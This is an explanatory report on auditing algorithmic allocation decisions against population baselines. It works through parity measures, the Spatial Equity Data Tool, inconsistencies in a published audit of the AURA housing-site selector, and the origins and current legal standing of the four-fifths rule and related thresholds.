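# Auditing Algorithmic Allocation Decisions Against Population Baselines

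## What does an audit of allocation outcomes compare?

An allocation decision determines which places or people receive a limited benefit or burden. A housing department makes one when it picks ten lots for subsidised flats, and a buildings inspectorate makes one when it has four thousand complaints and only enough staff for two hundred visits. Software used for these decisions usually scores and ranks every candidate, then gives officials the top of the list. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which introduces an audit toolkit of the same name, explains that the top of the ranking is the part that matters because an agency can act on only a small number of cases. *Autonomous AI Agents for Real-Time Affordable Housing Site Selection* (Imanov, Erisken and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind, AURA, which chooses sites for affordable housing.

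An outcome audit checks whether such choices favour some groups over others by comparing the list of chosen sites with public data on who lives where. Auditors often can't study the model itself, because the vendor refuses or the model is too complex to interpret. The list of chosen sites is much easier to get.

Even an auditor with full access may be able to compare only outcomes. To show that the algorithm wrongly passed over a building lot, the auditor would need to know how well housing there would have served its tenants, but none was built. Such knowledge of the right answers is usually called ground truth. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) explain that many legal and professional frameworks include outcome comparisons because these don't require ground truth.

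### Four steps and four measures

The auditor starts with a list of the chosen sites and their locations, then matches each site to its census tract, a small area, typically of a few thousand residents, for which the US Census Bureau publishes demographic estimates. To summarize the results by group, the auditor can average the tracts' demographic shares, or sort the tracts into types and count them. A common type is the majority-minority tract, where racial or ethnic minorities make up more than half of the residents. Finally, the auditor compares the summary with a baseline, which is the population or pool that the chosen sites should, on some view, resemble in composition.

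A hypothetical city has 100 tracts with 4,000 residents each. Forty of the tracts are majority-minority, and minorities make up 46 percent of all residents. An algorithm chooses ten tracts and puts one site in each. The minority shares of the chosen tracts are 72, 64, 55, 45, 38, 30, 25, 22, 18 and 11 percent. Three of the ten are majority-minority, and the average minority share is 38 percent.

The percentage-point gap is a group's share of the chosen minus its share of the baseline. Majority-minority tracts are 30 percent of the chosen tracts and 40 percent of the city's tracts, so the gap is −10 points. The representation ratio is the first share divided by the second, or 0.75. The selection rate is the fraction of a group's members, or of a type of site, that the algorithm chooses. Here it is 3 in 40 (7.5 percent) for majority-minority tracts and 7 in 60 (11.7 percent) for the rest. The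 impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which is 0.64 for majority-minority tracts.

An auditor who counts residents instead of tracts gets different numbers from the same ten sites. The chosen tracts contain 15,200 of the city's 184,000 minority residents and 24,800 of its 216,000 other residents.

| Measure | Counting tracts by type | Averaging residents |
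|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gap | 30% − 40% = −10 points | 38% − 46% = −8 points |
| Representation ratio | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Selection rates (minority, other) | 7.5%, 11.7% | 8.3%, 11.5% |
| Impact ratio | 0.64 | 0.72 |

A press officer could truthfully describe the gap as a shortfall of 8 percentage points, and a critic could say that majority-minority tracts won sites at 64 percent of the rate of other tracts. The choice of measure matters even more when a rule sets a cutoff, as the four-fifths rule does. This US employment guideline treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact.

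The impact ratio is lower than the representation ratio because the baseline includes the under-represented group itself, which pulls the representation ratio towards 1. The impact ratio compares the group only with the others. With two groups, if the less-selected one has share *s* among the chosen and *b* in the baseline, the impact ratio is (*s*/*b*) ÷ ((1 − *s*)/(1 − *b*)). The difference between the two ratios grows with the size of the group. If majority-minority tracts were 80 percent of the city and 70 percent of the chosen, the gap would still be −10 points and the representation ratio would be 0.88, but the impact ratio would drop to 0.58.

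Hiring audits usually use selection rates and impact ratios. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) requires both for software that screens job candidates. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which a tool advances 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, rates of 52 and 44 percent, for an impact ratio of 0.84. The denominators come from the employer's list of applicants. Auditors of a site selector have no such list, because census tracts do not apply for housing, so they have to decide which tracts count as candidates. Every number in the table above depends on that decision.

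### Statistical parity, and what it leaves out

These measures test for what computer scientists call statistical parity. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines it as a match between the demographics of the people who receive an outcome and those of the whole population. Others define it as equal selection rates across groups. Bargh and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent. Suppose a group of N₁ people has selection rate q₁, and the remaining N₀ people have rate q₀. The group's share of those chosen is q₁N₁/(q₁N₁ + q₀N₀) and its share of the population is N₁/(N₁ + N₀). These shares can be equal only if q₁ = q₀. In the invented city, parity would mean choosing 4 of the 40 majority-minority tracts and 6 of the 60 others, a rate of 10 percent for both.

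Terminology varies, so readers of audit reports should check which definition is in use. Saleiro and colleagues use "statistical parity" only when every group gets an equal share of the chosen set, which in the invented city would mean five sites for each type of tract.

Statistical parity does not account for need. Suppose three quarters of the city's most overcrowded tracts are majority-minority. An algorithm that ranked tracts perfectly by overcrowding would put seven or eight of its ten sites there, and a parity check against the 40 percent baseline would flag it. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that a perfect predictor cannot satisfy statistical parity when the true rate of the predicted outcome differs between groups. One fix is to require equal rates only among candidates that are alike on some legitimate factor, such as tracts with the same level of overcrowding. *Fairness in AI*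 (2024) calls this conditional statistical parity, which requires someone to decide which factors are legitimate.

Parity also does not measure which members of a group are chosen. Dwork and colleagues describe firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take little care to invite the strongest ones. A housing agency could similarly place the right number of sites in majority-minority tracts but always on the worst lots.

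The comparison also leaves out error rates. Let *p* be the fraction of a group that qualifies, TPR the fraction of the qualified whom the algorithm selects, and FPR the fraction of the unqualified whom it selects. The group's selection rate is *p*·TPR + (1 − *p*)·FPR. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR and qualify at rates p₀ and p₁, their selection rates differ by (p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR). This difference is zero only if the groups qualify at equal rates or if the algorithm selects the qualified and the unqualified equally often, which amounts to picking at random.

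Bargh and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. One model preselects 30 percent of each group, which is perfect parity, but it wrongly passes 10 percent of the experienced workers who would not repay and about 26 percent of the young workers who would not. Another model has the same error rates in both groups but preselects 43 percent of experienced workers and 34 percent of young workers. An outcome audit would clear the first model and flag the second. Whether that is the right result depends on how much harm the errors do and to whom, and the audit has no data on either.

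### A public implementation: the Spatial Equity Data Tool

Anyone with a spreadsheet of locations can run this kind of comparison on the Urban Institute's website. The institute, a research nonprofit in Washington, released its Spatial Equity Data Tool in September 2020 (Urban Institute, *Version History*). *Spatial Equity Data Tool Documentation* (Stern, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool as a quick check on whether place-based programmes and resources are spread equitably across neighbourhoods and demographic groups. The tool's demographic figures come from the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau survey of households, and the current web version pools data from 2018–22.

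The Urban Institute's Spatial Equity Data Tool assigns each uploaded point to a tract and discards points outside the area under study. For each demographic group, it averages the group's share across tracts, weighting each tract by its share of the points, and subtracts the group's share in the whole area. The result, called the demographic disparity score, is a gap in percentage points. *Spatial Equity Data Tool Algorithm* gives the example of a city with two equally populous tracts, one 20 percent Black and the other 40 percent, which makes the city 30 percent Black. If 80 percent of the points lie in the first tract, the weighted average is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24 percent, and the score is −6 points.

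Each point counts equally by default, but a user can weight points by size, which can change the result. Suppose that in the invented city each of the three sites in majority-minority tracts has 60 flats and each of the other seven has 20. Weighting by flats raises the average minority share from 38 to 47.6 percent, and the gap changes from −8 to +1.6 percentage points. The sample data in the Urban Institute's *Resource Datasets* include tax-credit housing projects in Alabama, weighted by number of low-income units.

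A second score, the geographic disparity score, compares places rather than groups. It is an area's share of the points minus its share of a baseline population, such as people with low incomes or households without internet access. A county with 3.3 percent of a state's points and 1.4 percent of its older residents scores +1.9 percentage points when older residents are the baseline.

Census figures for a single tract rest on small samples, so the tool uses the published margins of error to test each score at the 95 percent level and greys out those it cannot distinguish from zero. In an example from the Urban Institute's *Statistical Significance Calculations*, an area has half of the data points and an estimated 44 percent of the people, an apparent surplus of almost 6 percentage points. But given the margins of error, its true share of the people could be anywhere from 21.5 to 67.4 percent.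 Fifty percent is well inside that range, so the tool marks the surplus as not significant.

The test accounts only for survey error in the census figures. It treats the share of sites in each tract as fixed, as if the algorithm could not have chosen otherwise. If the census were perfect, every gap would count as significant, even one produced by a single site. A "significant" score therefore means that the gap is probably more than survey error. It does not show whether an even-handed process choosing ten sites would often produce a gap just as large.

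Errors in how a tool retrieves data can also make its results wrong. For about two weeks in March 2024, the tool showed wrong race and ethnicity results for its total-population baseline because an update had pulled the wrong census variables. The Urban Institute corrected the error and published a notice.

### Reading the sign, and what to do with a flag

Whether a score of +10 points is good or bad depends on what the algorithm allocates. In Planning Magazine's *Inside the Urban Institute's New Tool for Building Equity*, Sonia Torres Rodríguez of the Urban Institute says the tool's scores carry no value judgement. A city may want to over-represent under-resourced areas when it allocates after-school programmes, for example. The same score for arrests or fines would be a reason for concern. Saleiro and colleagues similarly distinguish assistive interventions, where the concern is that a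 group gets too little, from punitive ones, where the concern is that it gets too much.

Some allocations are punitive for one party and beneficial for another. Saleiro and colleagues class housing inspections as punitive because they can end in fines and repair bills. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which audits a system for sorting New York City building complaints by the income and racial composition of census tracts, treats equitable coverage as something residents are owed. For example, an inspection can lead to a landlord paying for a new boiler that heats a tenant's home. An auditor has to decide which party the audit concerns before interpreting the sign of the gap.

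Auditors can use a large gap as a reason to look closer, or a small gap as proof of fairness that ends the inquiry. The tool's makers intend the first use. The Urban Institute's *Interpreting the Results* warns that the scores cannot show why a gap exists, and gives possible explanations, some more innocent than others. A city may have put its public Wi-Fi in government buildings and downtown to serve tourists and businesses. Records of residents' service requests may reflect who tends to call, and arrest data may reflect where earlier policy sent the police. Ajjit Narayanan, one of the tool's creators, says in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Is Your Data Equitable?* that the tool is "only one part of a larger decision making process" that also needs local and community input.

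Certifying that an allocation is fair requires more evidence than flagging a possible disparity. A mistaken flag wastes some staff time, so a rough comparison may be enough to raise one. A mistaken certificate can leave a real disparity in place for years. The absence of a significant gap is weak support for a certificate, since noisy data produce that result whether or not a disparity exists. Baltimore's planners made a modest claim after running the city's road resurfacing projects from 2019 to 2024 through the tool. Planning Magazine reports that they did not find a clear pattern of inequity. Eli Pousson, the planning department's data lead, hoped to check playgrounds, recreation facilities and water lines next.

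## What did one audit of an AI housing-site selector report?

Imanov and colleagues report that the choices made in New York by AURA, their housing-site selector, "align with city demographics". This is a bolder claim than Baltimore's planners made for their roads, and the paper supports it with two comparisons.

AURA is a reinforcement-learning system: it learns by trying many choices and receiving a numerical reward for each. It looks for sets of building parcels that score well on access to transit and jobs, environmental impact, cost, and social equity, while obeying 127 regulatory constraints such as zoning rules. Because these goals conflict, AURA trains 20 versions of itself, each giving the goals different weights. It keeps a plan only if every alternative that does better on one goal does worse on another. In New York, AURA reportedly chose 25 sites from 12,847 parcels for a Housing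 Authority initiative to build 15,000 affordable homes. Planners adjusted the weights 47 times before settling on the final recommendations.

### The rule and the result

Regular audits compare the demographics of the selected sites with those of the whole city and flag any over- or under-representation above 20 percent. Imanov and colleagues describe this rule in one sentence and do not say whether they mean 20 percentage points or 20 percent of a group's share.

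| Type of tract | Share of chosen sites | Share of the city | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-minority | 42% | 41% | +1 point |
| Low-income | 38% | 37% | +1 point |

Both gaps are well within the limit on either reading, so the audit raises no flag. The paper contrasts this with the city's developments of 2010–2015, which put 67 percent of sites in low-income tracts and, according to the paper, perpetuated segregation.

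A reader can test most of these figures with arithmetic and a census table, and several of them fail.

### Twenty-five sites or twenty-four?

Each of the 25 sites is 4 percent of the total, so the share in majority-minority tracts could be 40 or 44 percent but not 42, and the share in low-income tracts could be 36 or 40 percent but not 38.

The likely explanation comes later, where Imanov and colleagues report that public comment led to the removal of three sites and the addition of two, leaving 24. Ten of 24 is 41.7 percent, which rounds to 42, and nine of 24 is 37.5 percent, which rounds to 38. No smaller number of sites can produce both figures. Twenty-six sites could, but nothing in the paper suggests that number. Both results are as close to the city's figures as 24 sites allow, although even a fair lottery would usually differ from them by more.

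If the audit covered 24 sites, it assessed a list that AURA and the public made together. Up to two of the ten sites in majority-minority tracts could be the public's additions, and up to three of the removed sites could also have been in such tracts. AURA's original list could therefore have had 8 to 13 of its 25 sites in such tracts, or 32 to 52 percent. Readers cannot tell from the published figure whether the algorithm's own list matched the city or whether it did so only after objectors changed it.

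### Forty-one percent of what?

Imanov and colleagues label the 41 percent "city population", which suggests a count of people. The 42 percent beside it is a share of sites, grouped by type of tract. According to the New York City Department of City Planning's *Decennial Census Data For New York City's 59 Community Districts* (2021), white non-Hispanic residents made up 30.9 percent of the city in 2020, or 2.72 million of 8.80 million people. About 69 percent of New Yorkers therefore belong to minorities, but many readers will take the comparison to mean that 41 percent do.

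A more charitable reading is that 41 percent of New Yorkers live in majority-minority tracts. The census totals make this possible only in an extreme case:

- The other 59 percent of residents would live in tracts where minorities are at most half of the population. Those tracts could contribute at most 29.5 points to the citywide minority share of 69.1 percent.
- The remaining 39.6 points would have to come from the 41 percent of residents in majority-minority tracts.
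- Minorities would then have to average almost 97 percent of the population in those tracts, even if every other tract in the city were exactly half minority.

In the Bronx as a whole, minorities are 91 percent of residents. Counting tracts instead of people changes little if tracts have similar populations.

A more realistic baseline might assume that minorities average 91 percent of residents in majority-minority tracts and 30 percent elsewhere. Then 64 percent of New Yorkers would live in majority-minority tracts. AURA's 42 percent would fall 22 points short, with a representation ratio of 0.65, and its own rule would flag the shortfall whether "20 percent" means percentage points or a relative difference. If the average elsewhere were 40 percent, the baseline would be 57 percent, the shortfall 15 points and the ratio 0.73. The rule would then flag the shortfall only if "20 percent" means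 a relative difference. These calculations assume that the whole city is the right baseline, though AURA could choose only from parcels that were available for building.

### Low-income tracts and tax credits

The second comparison conflicts with another of AURA's reported results. The main federal subsidy for affordable housing in the United States is the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit, which is 30 percent larger for projects in Qualified Census Tracts. Imanov and colleagues define these as areas where at least half of households earn less than 60 percent of the area's median income. They report that 18 of AURA's 25 sites qualify, compared with 14 in the plan that human experts drew up. (They call this 23 percent more, but it is 29 percent more.)

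Seventy-two percent of the sites are in Qualified Census Tracts, which meet a federal low-income test, yet only 38 percent are in "low-income tracts". The changes after public comment cannot explain the difference. Even if all three removed sites were in Qualified Census Tracts and neither new one was, 15 of the resulting 24 sites would still qualify, but the audit counts only nine.

The paper never defines "low-income tract", and a stricter definition than the federal one could leave out some of the 15. But a stricter definition should also cover less of the city, and the paper's citywide figure for low-income tracts, 37 percent, is higher than the 34.2 percent it gives for Qualified Census Tracts in New York. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the second may describe candidate parcels rather than the whole city. The paper may also use "eligible" loosely. Neither possibility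 is easy to check without a list of the sites.

The audit's result depends on which figure is right. If 72 percent of the sites are in low-income tracts and the baseline is 34.2 percent, the gap is 38 points and the representation ratio is 2.1, which the rule would flag as over-representation on either reading. The share would also exceed the 67 percent that the authors criticise in 2010–2015 developments. They present the 18 qualifying sites as a success because the sites attract more subsidy, and the 38 percent as a success because it avoids concentrating poverty. These aims conflict, and an audit that reports only the second hides the trade-off.

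### Auditing a constraint

Imanov and colleagues require AURA to place at least 30 percent of sites in majority-minority tracts, which means at least eight in a list of 24. AURA is therefore not choosing freely when its selections match the city.

This floor makes half of the audit redundant. Against the paper's baseline of 41 percent, a shortfall of more than 20 percent of the group's share would mean seven or fewer of the 24 sites, and a shortfall of more than 20 percentage points would mean five or fewer. No list of 24 sites that meets the floor can trigger either flag. With 25 sites, the one exception is a count of eight, or 32 percent, which is just below the stricter flag's threshold of 32.8 percent.

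For under-representation of majority-minority tracts, the audit mostly checks whether the software followed an instruction. This is somewhat useful, since a programming error, an outdated census file, or a late change by officials could break the floor. But passing the check is poor evidence that AURA has no tendency to avoid such tracts. Similarly, a recruiter ordered to interview at least three women will list three whatever the recruiter thinks of female candidates.

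Running AURA without the floor would show how much the floor affects where it puts the sites. If the share stayed near 42 percent, the floor made little difference. If it fell to 15 percent, the other goals push housing away from majority-minority tracts and only the constraint prevents it. Imanov and colleagues ran six such experiments on other parts of the system, such as the component that checks regulations, but report none for the fairness constraints.

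Besides the floor, AURA's reward for social equity also influences which sites the system selects. It includes a term for "demographic diversity", which the paper does not define. If that term rewards a mix of tracts like the city's, the system was optimising for something close to what the audit measures, and the two sites above the minimum of eight would be weak evidence too.

The constraint sets only a minimum, so the audit can still test whether AURA puts too many sites in majority-minority tracts. The paper mentions no minimum or maximum for low-income tracts, so that comparison could have shown whether the algorithm tends to favor or avoid them, but its figures were inconsistent.

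### An equity index with an unclear direction

Imanov and colleagues also report a "social equity index", which they define as a Gini coefficient of the sites' geographic distribution and demographic diversity. Economists commonly use this coefficient to measure income inequality. Here it measures how unevenly the sites are spread across districts:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |nᵢ − nⱼ| ÷ (2D²n̄)

In this formula, D is the number of districts, nᵢ is the number of sites in district i, and n̄ is the average number per district. The result is 0 if every district has the same number of sites, and it approaches 1 if a single district has them all. The authors state that lower values are better, but they report 0.81 for AURA's plan and 0.68 for the experts' plan, and call AURA's more equitable. By their definition, AURA would be the least equitable of the seven methods compared, and the method that simply minimises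 cost would be the most equitable, at 0.49.

Reversing the scale, for instance by subtracting the coefficient from 1, does not produce the reported number either. The paper says that AURA's 25 sites are spread over 23 of the city's 59 community districts, so at least 21 of those districts must have exactly one site each. The formula then gives about 0.64 however the remaining sites are distributed, or 0.36 if the scale is reversed. The demographic part of the index might account for the difference, but the paper gives no formula for it. The paper also reports the same pair of values, 0.81 and 0.68, as an average over eight cities, so it is unclear whether anyone calculated the index for New York separately.

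A second fairness constraint requires the same coefficient to stay below 0.85. This limit is loose, since a plan could put all 25 sites in ten of the 59 districts and still pass. With three sites in each of five districts and two in each of the other five, the coefficient would be 0.847. Another rule calls for at least two sites per district, which is impossible for 25 sites in 23 community districts. The rule makes sense only if "district" there means one of the city's five boroughs.

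### Evidence for the deployment

The paper is the only source for AURA's use in New York, so its figures are safer as an example of how developers report such audits than as facts about the city's housing. The five authors describe the project as a partnership with the New York City Housing Authority and thank it for its help, but they all work at universities in Denmark, Turkey and Latvia, not at the authority.

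The dates are hard to reconcile. Imanov and colleagues date AURA's recommendations to February 2026, and their manuscript is marked as received on 3 February. Yet they describe changes that followed public comment, which they say lasts 60 days. They also report that eight sites had planning approval by February. Either the recommendations came out months earlier, or the authors revised the text later without changing the date, or some of these events had not happened yet.

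City records contain no evidence of the deployment, though they can't rule it out. A local law requires New York's agencies to disclose the algorithmic tools that help them make decisions affecting the public. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools that 19 agencies used in 2025. The Housing Authority and the Department of Housing Preservation and Development reported none. The Department of City Planning reported one, which tags and summarises residents' comments on neighbourhood plans.

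That list would not include a tool that the Housing Authority first used in 2026. But the paper says that planners came to trust AURA after "successful pilot projects", and its manuscript was received on 3 February, which leaves little time for pilots in 2026. If the pilots took place in 2025 and helped decide where to build, they should probably have been on the list. Still, an agency can leave a tool out, and City & State (2026) reports that critics consider the list imperfect.

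The city's announced building plans do not match the paper's description either. City Limits' *The Mamdani Administration Wants to Build Housing Here. And Here. And Here* (2026) reports that the mayor plans 50,000 affordable homes on 100 city-owned lots, while AURA's initiative has 15,000 homes on 25 sites. The two could be separate programmes. A list of AURA's sites would show whether they are, and would let anyone with census data repeat the audit. Imanov and colleagues give the address of a city web page that they say documents every recommendation, but their paper names only a few neighbourhoods.

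## Where do thresholds such as 20 percent come from, and what do they measure?

The 20 percent limit in AURA's audit rule probably derives partly from the four-fifths rule, the 0.8 cutoff for impact ratios that American employers have used for almost fifty years. Officials wrote the four-fifths rule as a quick way to spot suspicious hiring figures, without building sites in mind, and attached conditions that people who borrow the number often omit.

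### A California committee and four federal agencies

In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that an employer could break the law without intending to discriminate. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disadvantaged Black applicants and employees, and neither had much to do with job performance. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, or adverse impact in hiring. Since almost any test favours one group a little, regulators had to decide how large a difference was worth pursuing.

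*Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009) traces the 80 percent figure to a panel of 32 professionals that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971. The commission's guidelines of October 1972 were the first government document to use the figure to test for adverse impact. By the end of 1976, federal agencies had two rival sets of guidelines. In 1978 four of the agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted a single set, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which made the 80 percent, or four-fifths, rule national policy.

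The agencies illustrated the four-fifths rule in the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers to Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) with an employer that hires 60 percent of white, 51 percent of Black, 48 percent of Hispanic and 45 percent of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. The rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians, because a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes.

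The EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* calls the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" and "a practical device" for keeping investigators' attention on serious discrepancies. Some civil-rights groups had objected that the rule would permit some unlawful discrimination. The agencies answered that it does not define discrimination and does not apply in every case. They gave reasons for having a simple cutoff but none for choosing four fifths over, say, three quarters.

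### Size and chance

Some employers and professionals wanted the agencies to replace the four-fifths rule with a test of statistical significance. Such a test assesses whether chance alone could easily have produced a difference as large as the one observed, while the four-fifths rule measures only the size of the difference. The agencies kept the rule because most employers do not fill enough positions in any one job for a significance test to be much use, and because courts had found adverse impact without one.

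The guidelines themselves allow for chance. Under section 4D, which the EEOC (2024) still published in the same form decades later, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Suppose an employer has five male and five female applicants and hires two of the men and one of the women. The impact ratio is 0.5, but hiring one more woman in place of a man would have reversed the disparity. In such cases, investigators may look at the employer's record over a longer period, or at the results when other employers used the same procedure in similar circumstances.

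An employer can pass the four-fifths rule and still cause adverse impact, because a smaller difference may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". If a company with 10,000 male and 10,000 female applicants hires 50 percent of the men and 45 percent of the women, the ratio is 0.9, above the 0.8 threshold. But chance would almost never produce that difference, and 500 fewer women than men are hired. Groups that make up less than 2 percent of the relevant labour force are exempt from the calculation.

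AURA's audit has none of these provisions, and its published rule is only a percentage. It covers 24 sites, and the agencies told investigators to look for more evidence when numbers are that small.

The guidelines also bear on which list an auditor should examine. Investigators look first at the outcome of the whole hiring process, which the agencies call the "bottom line". If that shows no adverse impact, they usually don't examine the individual steps. Employees' representatives objected in 1978 that an employer could use an unjustified test to exclude many minority applicants and then offset this by hiring enough of those who passed. Four years later, in *Connecticut v. Teal*, the Supreme Court held that a good bottom line was no defence for a discriminatory step. An audit of AURA's 24 sites after public comment is a bottom-line check.

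### The rule's legal standing in December 2026

Even at its strongest, the four-fifths rule was a small part of disparate impact law. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise responsible AI researchers for treating it as the whole. In court, the person suing must first show that a particular practice caused a disparity. The employer can then argue that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. An impact ratio addresses only part of the first step.

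The federal government is now abandoning the rule. Allen and Timko report in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* that President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that the EEOC stopped investigating complaints based on disparate impact alone from 30 September 2025. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department declared the guidelines unconstitutional in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

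The opinion's main argument is that an employer who can be liable for unequal results, whatever the intention, has a reason to make decisions by race until the results are equal. The lawyers' leading example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which had to choose between keeping the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done best and throwing them out because of the racial disparity. The lawyers consider disparate-impact liability lawful only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. They would also make the employer's defence much easier. The Justice Department told businesses that they need only show that a practice is reasonable or useful, or that it helps to serve a valid business purpose.

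The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a race-neutral step as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. A city that moved two housing sites to satisfy a demographic audit would be doing something close to that. So would a developer who required at least 30 percent of sites to go to majority-minority tracts, as AURA's developer did. The opinion concerns employers and does not settle the law for housing, but its reasoning seems to apply there too.

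The federal government is withdrawing the guidelines in stages. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from its hiring regulations through an interim rule, which took effect on 31 July according to the law firm NT Lakis. The EEOC's version, which matters most to private employers, remained valid at that point. The law firm Ogletree reported that the EEOC planned to publish a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the interpretive parts, effective January 2027, and to propose separately that the record-keeping requirements be dropped. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency had sent its proposal to the White House for review by 20 October. No news of a final rule had appeared by early December.

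Rescission would leave Title VII in place. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so workers and state agencies can still bring claims. Ogletree advises employers to keep collecting the data. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers. An employer who relied on the opinion could still lose in court.

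Allen and Timko describe four states that moved in the opposite direction, adopting new provisions between October 2025 and January 2026. California and New Jersey wrote disparate-impact liability into their rules and incorporated the Uniform Guidelines, so the Guidelines may still apply there after their federal repeal. New York amended its human rights law to cover practices with a discriminatory effect, whatever their motive. Illinois prohibited employers from using AI that results in discrimination, even if it is unintentional.

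None of this made the four-fifths rule a standard for housing sites. Housing claims usually come under the Fair Housing Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that act but set no numerical threshold. The case was about where Texas had placed projects with the same kind of tax credit that AURA's sites attract.

### Thresholds in transit, environmental review and medicine

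Other fields have had to choose their own thresholds, and in public transport the agencies under audit choose them. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including most American transit agencies. In a 2012 circular, the Federal Transit Administration told large agencies to check whether fare changes and major service changes have a disparate impact on minority riders. Each agency sets its own threshold, but must consult the public and get its board's approval. Federal training material uses 2 percent and 10 percent as examples.

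The choice between a 2-point and a 10-point threshold can decide the result. Suppose minorities are 50 percent of an agency's riders and 56 percent of the riders on the routes it plans to cut. That 6-point difference counts as a disparate impact under the 2-point threshold, so the agency must look for ways to avoid or reduce it and justify whatever remains. Under the 10-point threshold, the agency can go ahead. Its managers know roughly which routes they may want to cut, so they have a motive to choose the larger number. The circular limits this by requiring an agency to keep its threshold until it next submits its civil-rights programme, normally every three years. TransitCenter, a foundation that works to improve public transport, nevertheless says the requirements are easy to game.

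The legal basis for such checks is also weakening. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations. The National Law Review reports that the department will no longer bring enforcement actions on that basis, though data on unequal outcomes can still help prove intentional discrimination. Transit agencies answer to the Department of Transportation, which has separate regulations.

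Environmental reviewers have used thresholds for a different purpose, to decide which neighbourhoods need a closer look before the government approves a project such as a highway or nuclear plant. In 1997 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality advised agencies to identify a minority population where minorities exceed 50 percent of residents, or where their share is "meaningfully greater" than in the surrounding population. It did not define "meaningfully", and some reviewers settled on 10 percentage points. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used 20 points above the county or state figure, with 50 percent as an alternative threshold, as it set out in a 2004 policy statement.

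Which of these two triggers is easier to meet depends on the minority share of the surrounding area. In a state where minorities are 10 percent of residents, a neighbourhood meets the 20-point margin at 30 percent, well below the 50 percent trigger. In New York City, where minorities are about 69 percent of residents, the 50 percent trigger would include neighbourhoods with a smaller minority share than the city average, while a 20-point margin over the city would require 89 percent. President Trump revoked the 1994 executive order behind these reviews in January 2025, so the thresholds are now mainly useful as a record of how agencies turned a vague instruction into a number.

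Medical researchers check whether women are adequately represented in drug trials by dividing women's share of the participants by women's share of the patients with the disease. Pamela Scott of the US Food and Drug Administration and colleagues applied this measure to heart drugs in 2018 and treated a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as adequate. Trials for heart failure fell well short, at 0.5 to 0.6. The measure is the representation ratio with a tolerance band of 20 percent on either side, and it is probably the closest match in another field to what AURA's audit rule appears to mean. Its baseline is also carefully chosen, since comparing participants with all adults would have given a different answer for any disease that affects one sex more than the other.

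### Three meanings of 20 percent

A limit of 20 percent can therefore mean at least three things:

- A relative band allows a group's share of the chosen sites to differ from its baseline share by up to 20 percent of that baseline share. The representation ratio must stay between 0.8 and 1.2.
- A percentage-point band allows the two shares to differ by up to 20 points.
- The four-fifths rule requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8.

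People often treat the relative band and the four-fifths rule as the same test because both use 0.8. They are different, and the formula that converts one ratio into the other follows from the selection rates. Suppose an algorithm chooses *n* of a city's *N* tracts, and that majority-minority tracts are a share *b* of the city's tracts and a share *s* of the chosen ones. There are *bN* majority-minority tracts and the algorithm chooses *sn* of them, so their selection rate is *sn*/(*bN*). The rate for all other tracts is (1 − *s*)*n*/((1 − *b*)*N*). Dividing the first rate by the second cancels *n* and *N*:

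impact ratio = (*s*/*b*) ÷ ((1 − *s*)/(1 − *b*))

This holds when majority-minority tracts have the lower rate. If they have the higher rate, the ratio is inverted. With more than two groups, an auditor can divide each group's representation ratio by the highest group's and get the same impact ratios as from the selection rates.

If we accept for now the 41 percent baseline that AURA's developers use, a list with 8 of 24 sites in majority-minority tracts has a representation ratio of 0.333/0.41, or 0.81, which passes. The ratio for the other tracts is 0.667/0.59, or 1.13. Dividing 0.81 by 1.13 gives an impact ratio of 0.72, which fails. The gap between the list's 33.3 percent and the 41 percent baseline is just under 8 percentage points, far inside a 20-point band.

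| Meaning of "20 percent" | Shares that pass with a 41% baseline | Passing counts out of 24 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Relative band | 32.8% to 49.2% | 8 to 11 |
| Percentage-point band | 21% to 61% | 6 to 14 |
| Four-fifths rule, applied in both directions | 35.7% to 46.5% | 9 to 11 |

AURA's minimum of eight sites prevents a flag for under-representation under either of the first two meanings, but the four-fifths rule would flag a list that only just meets that minimum.

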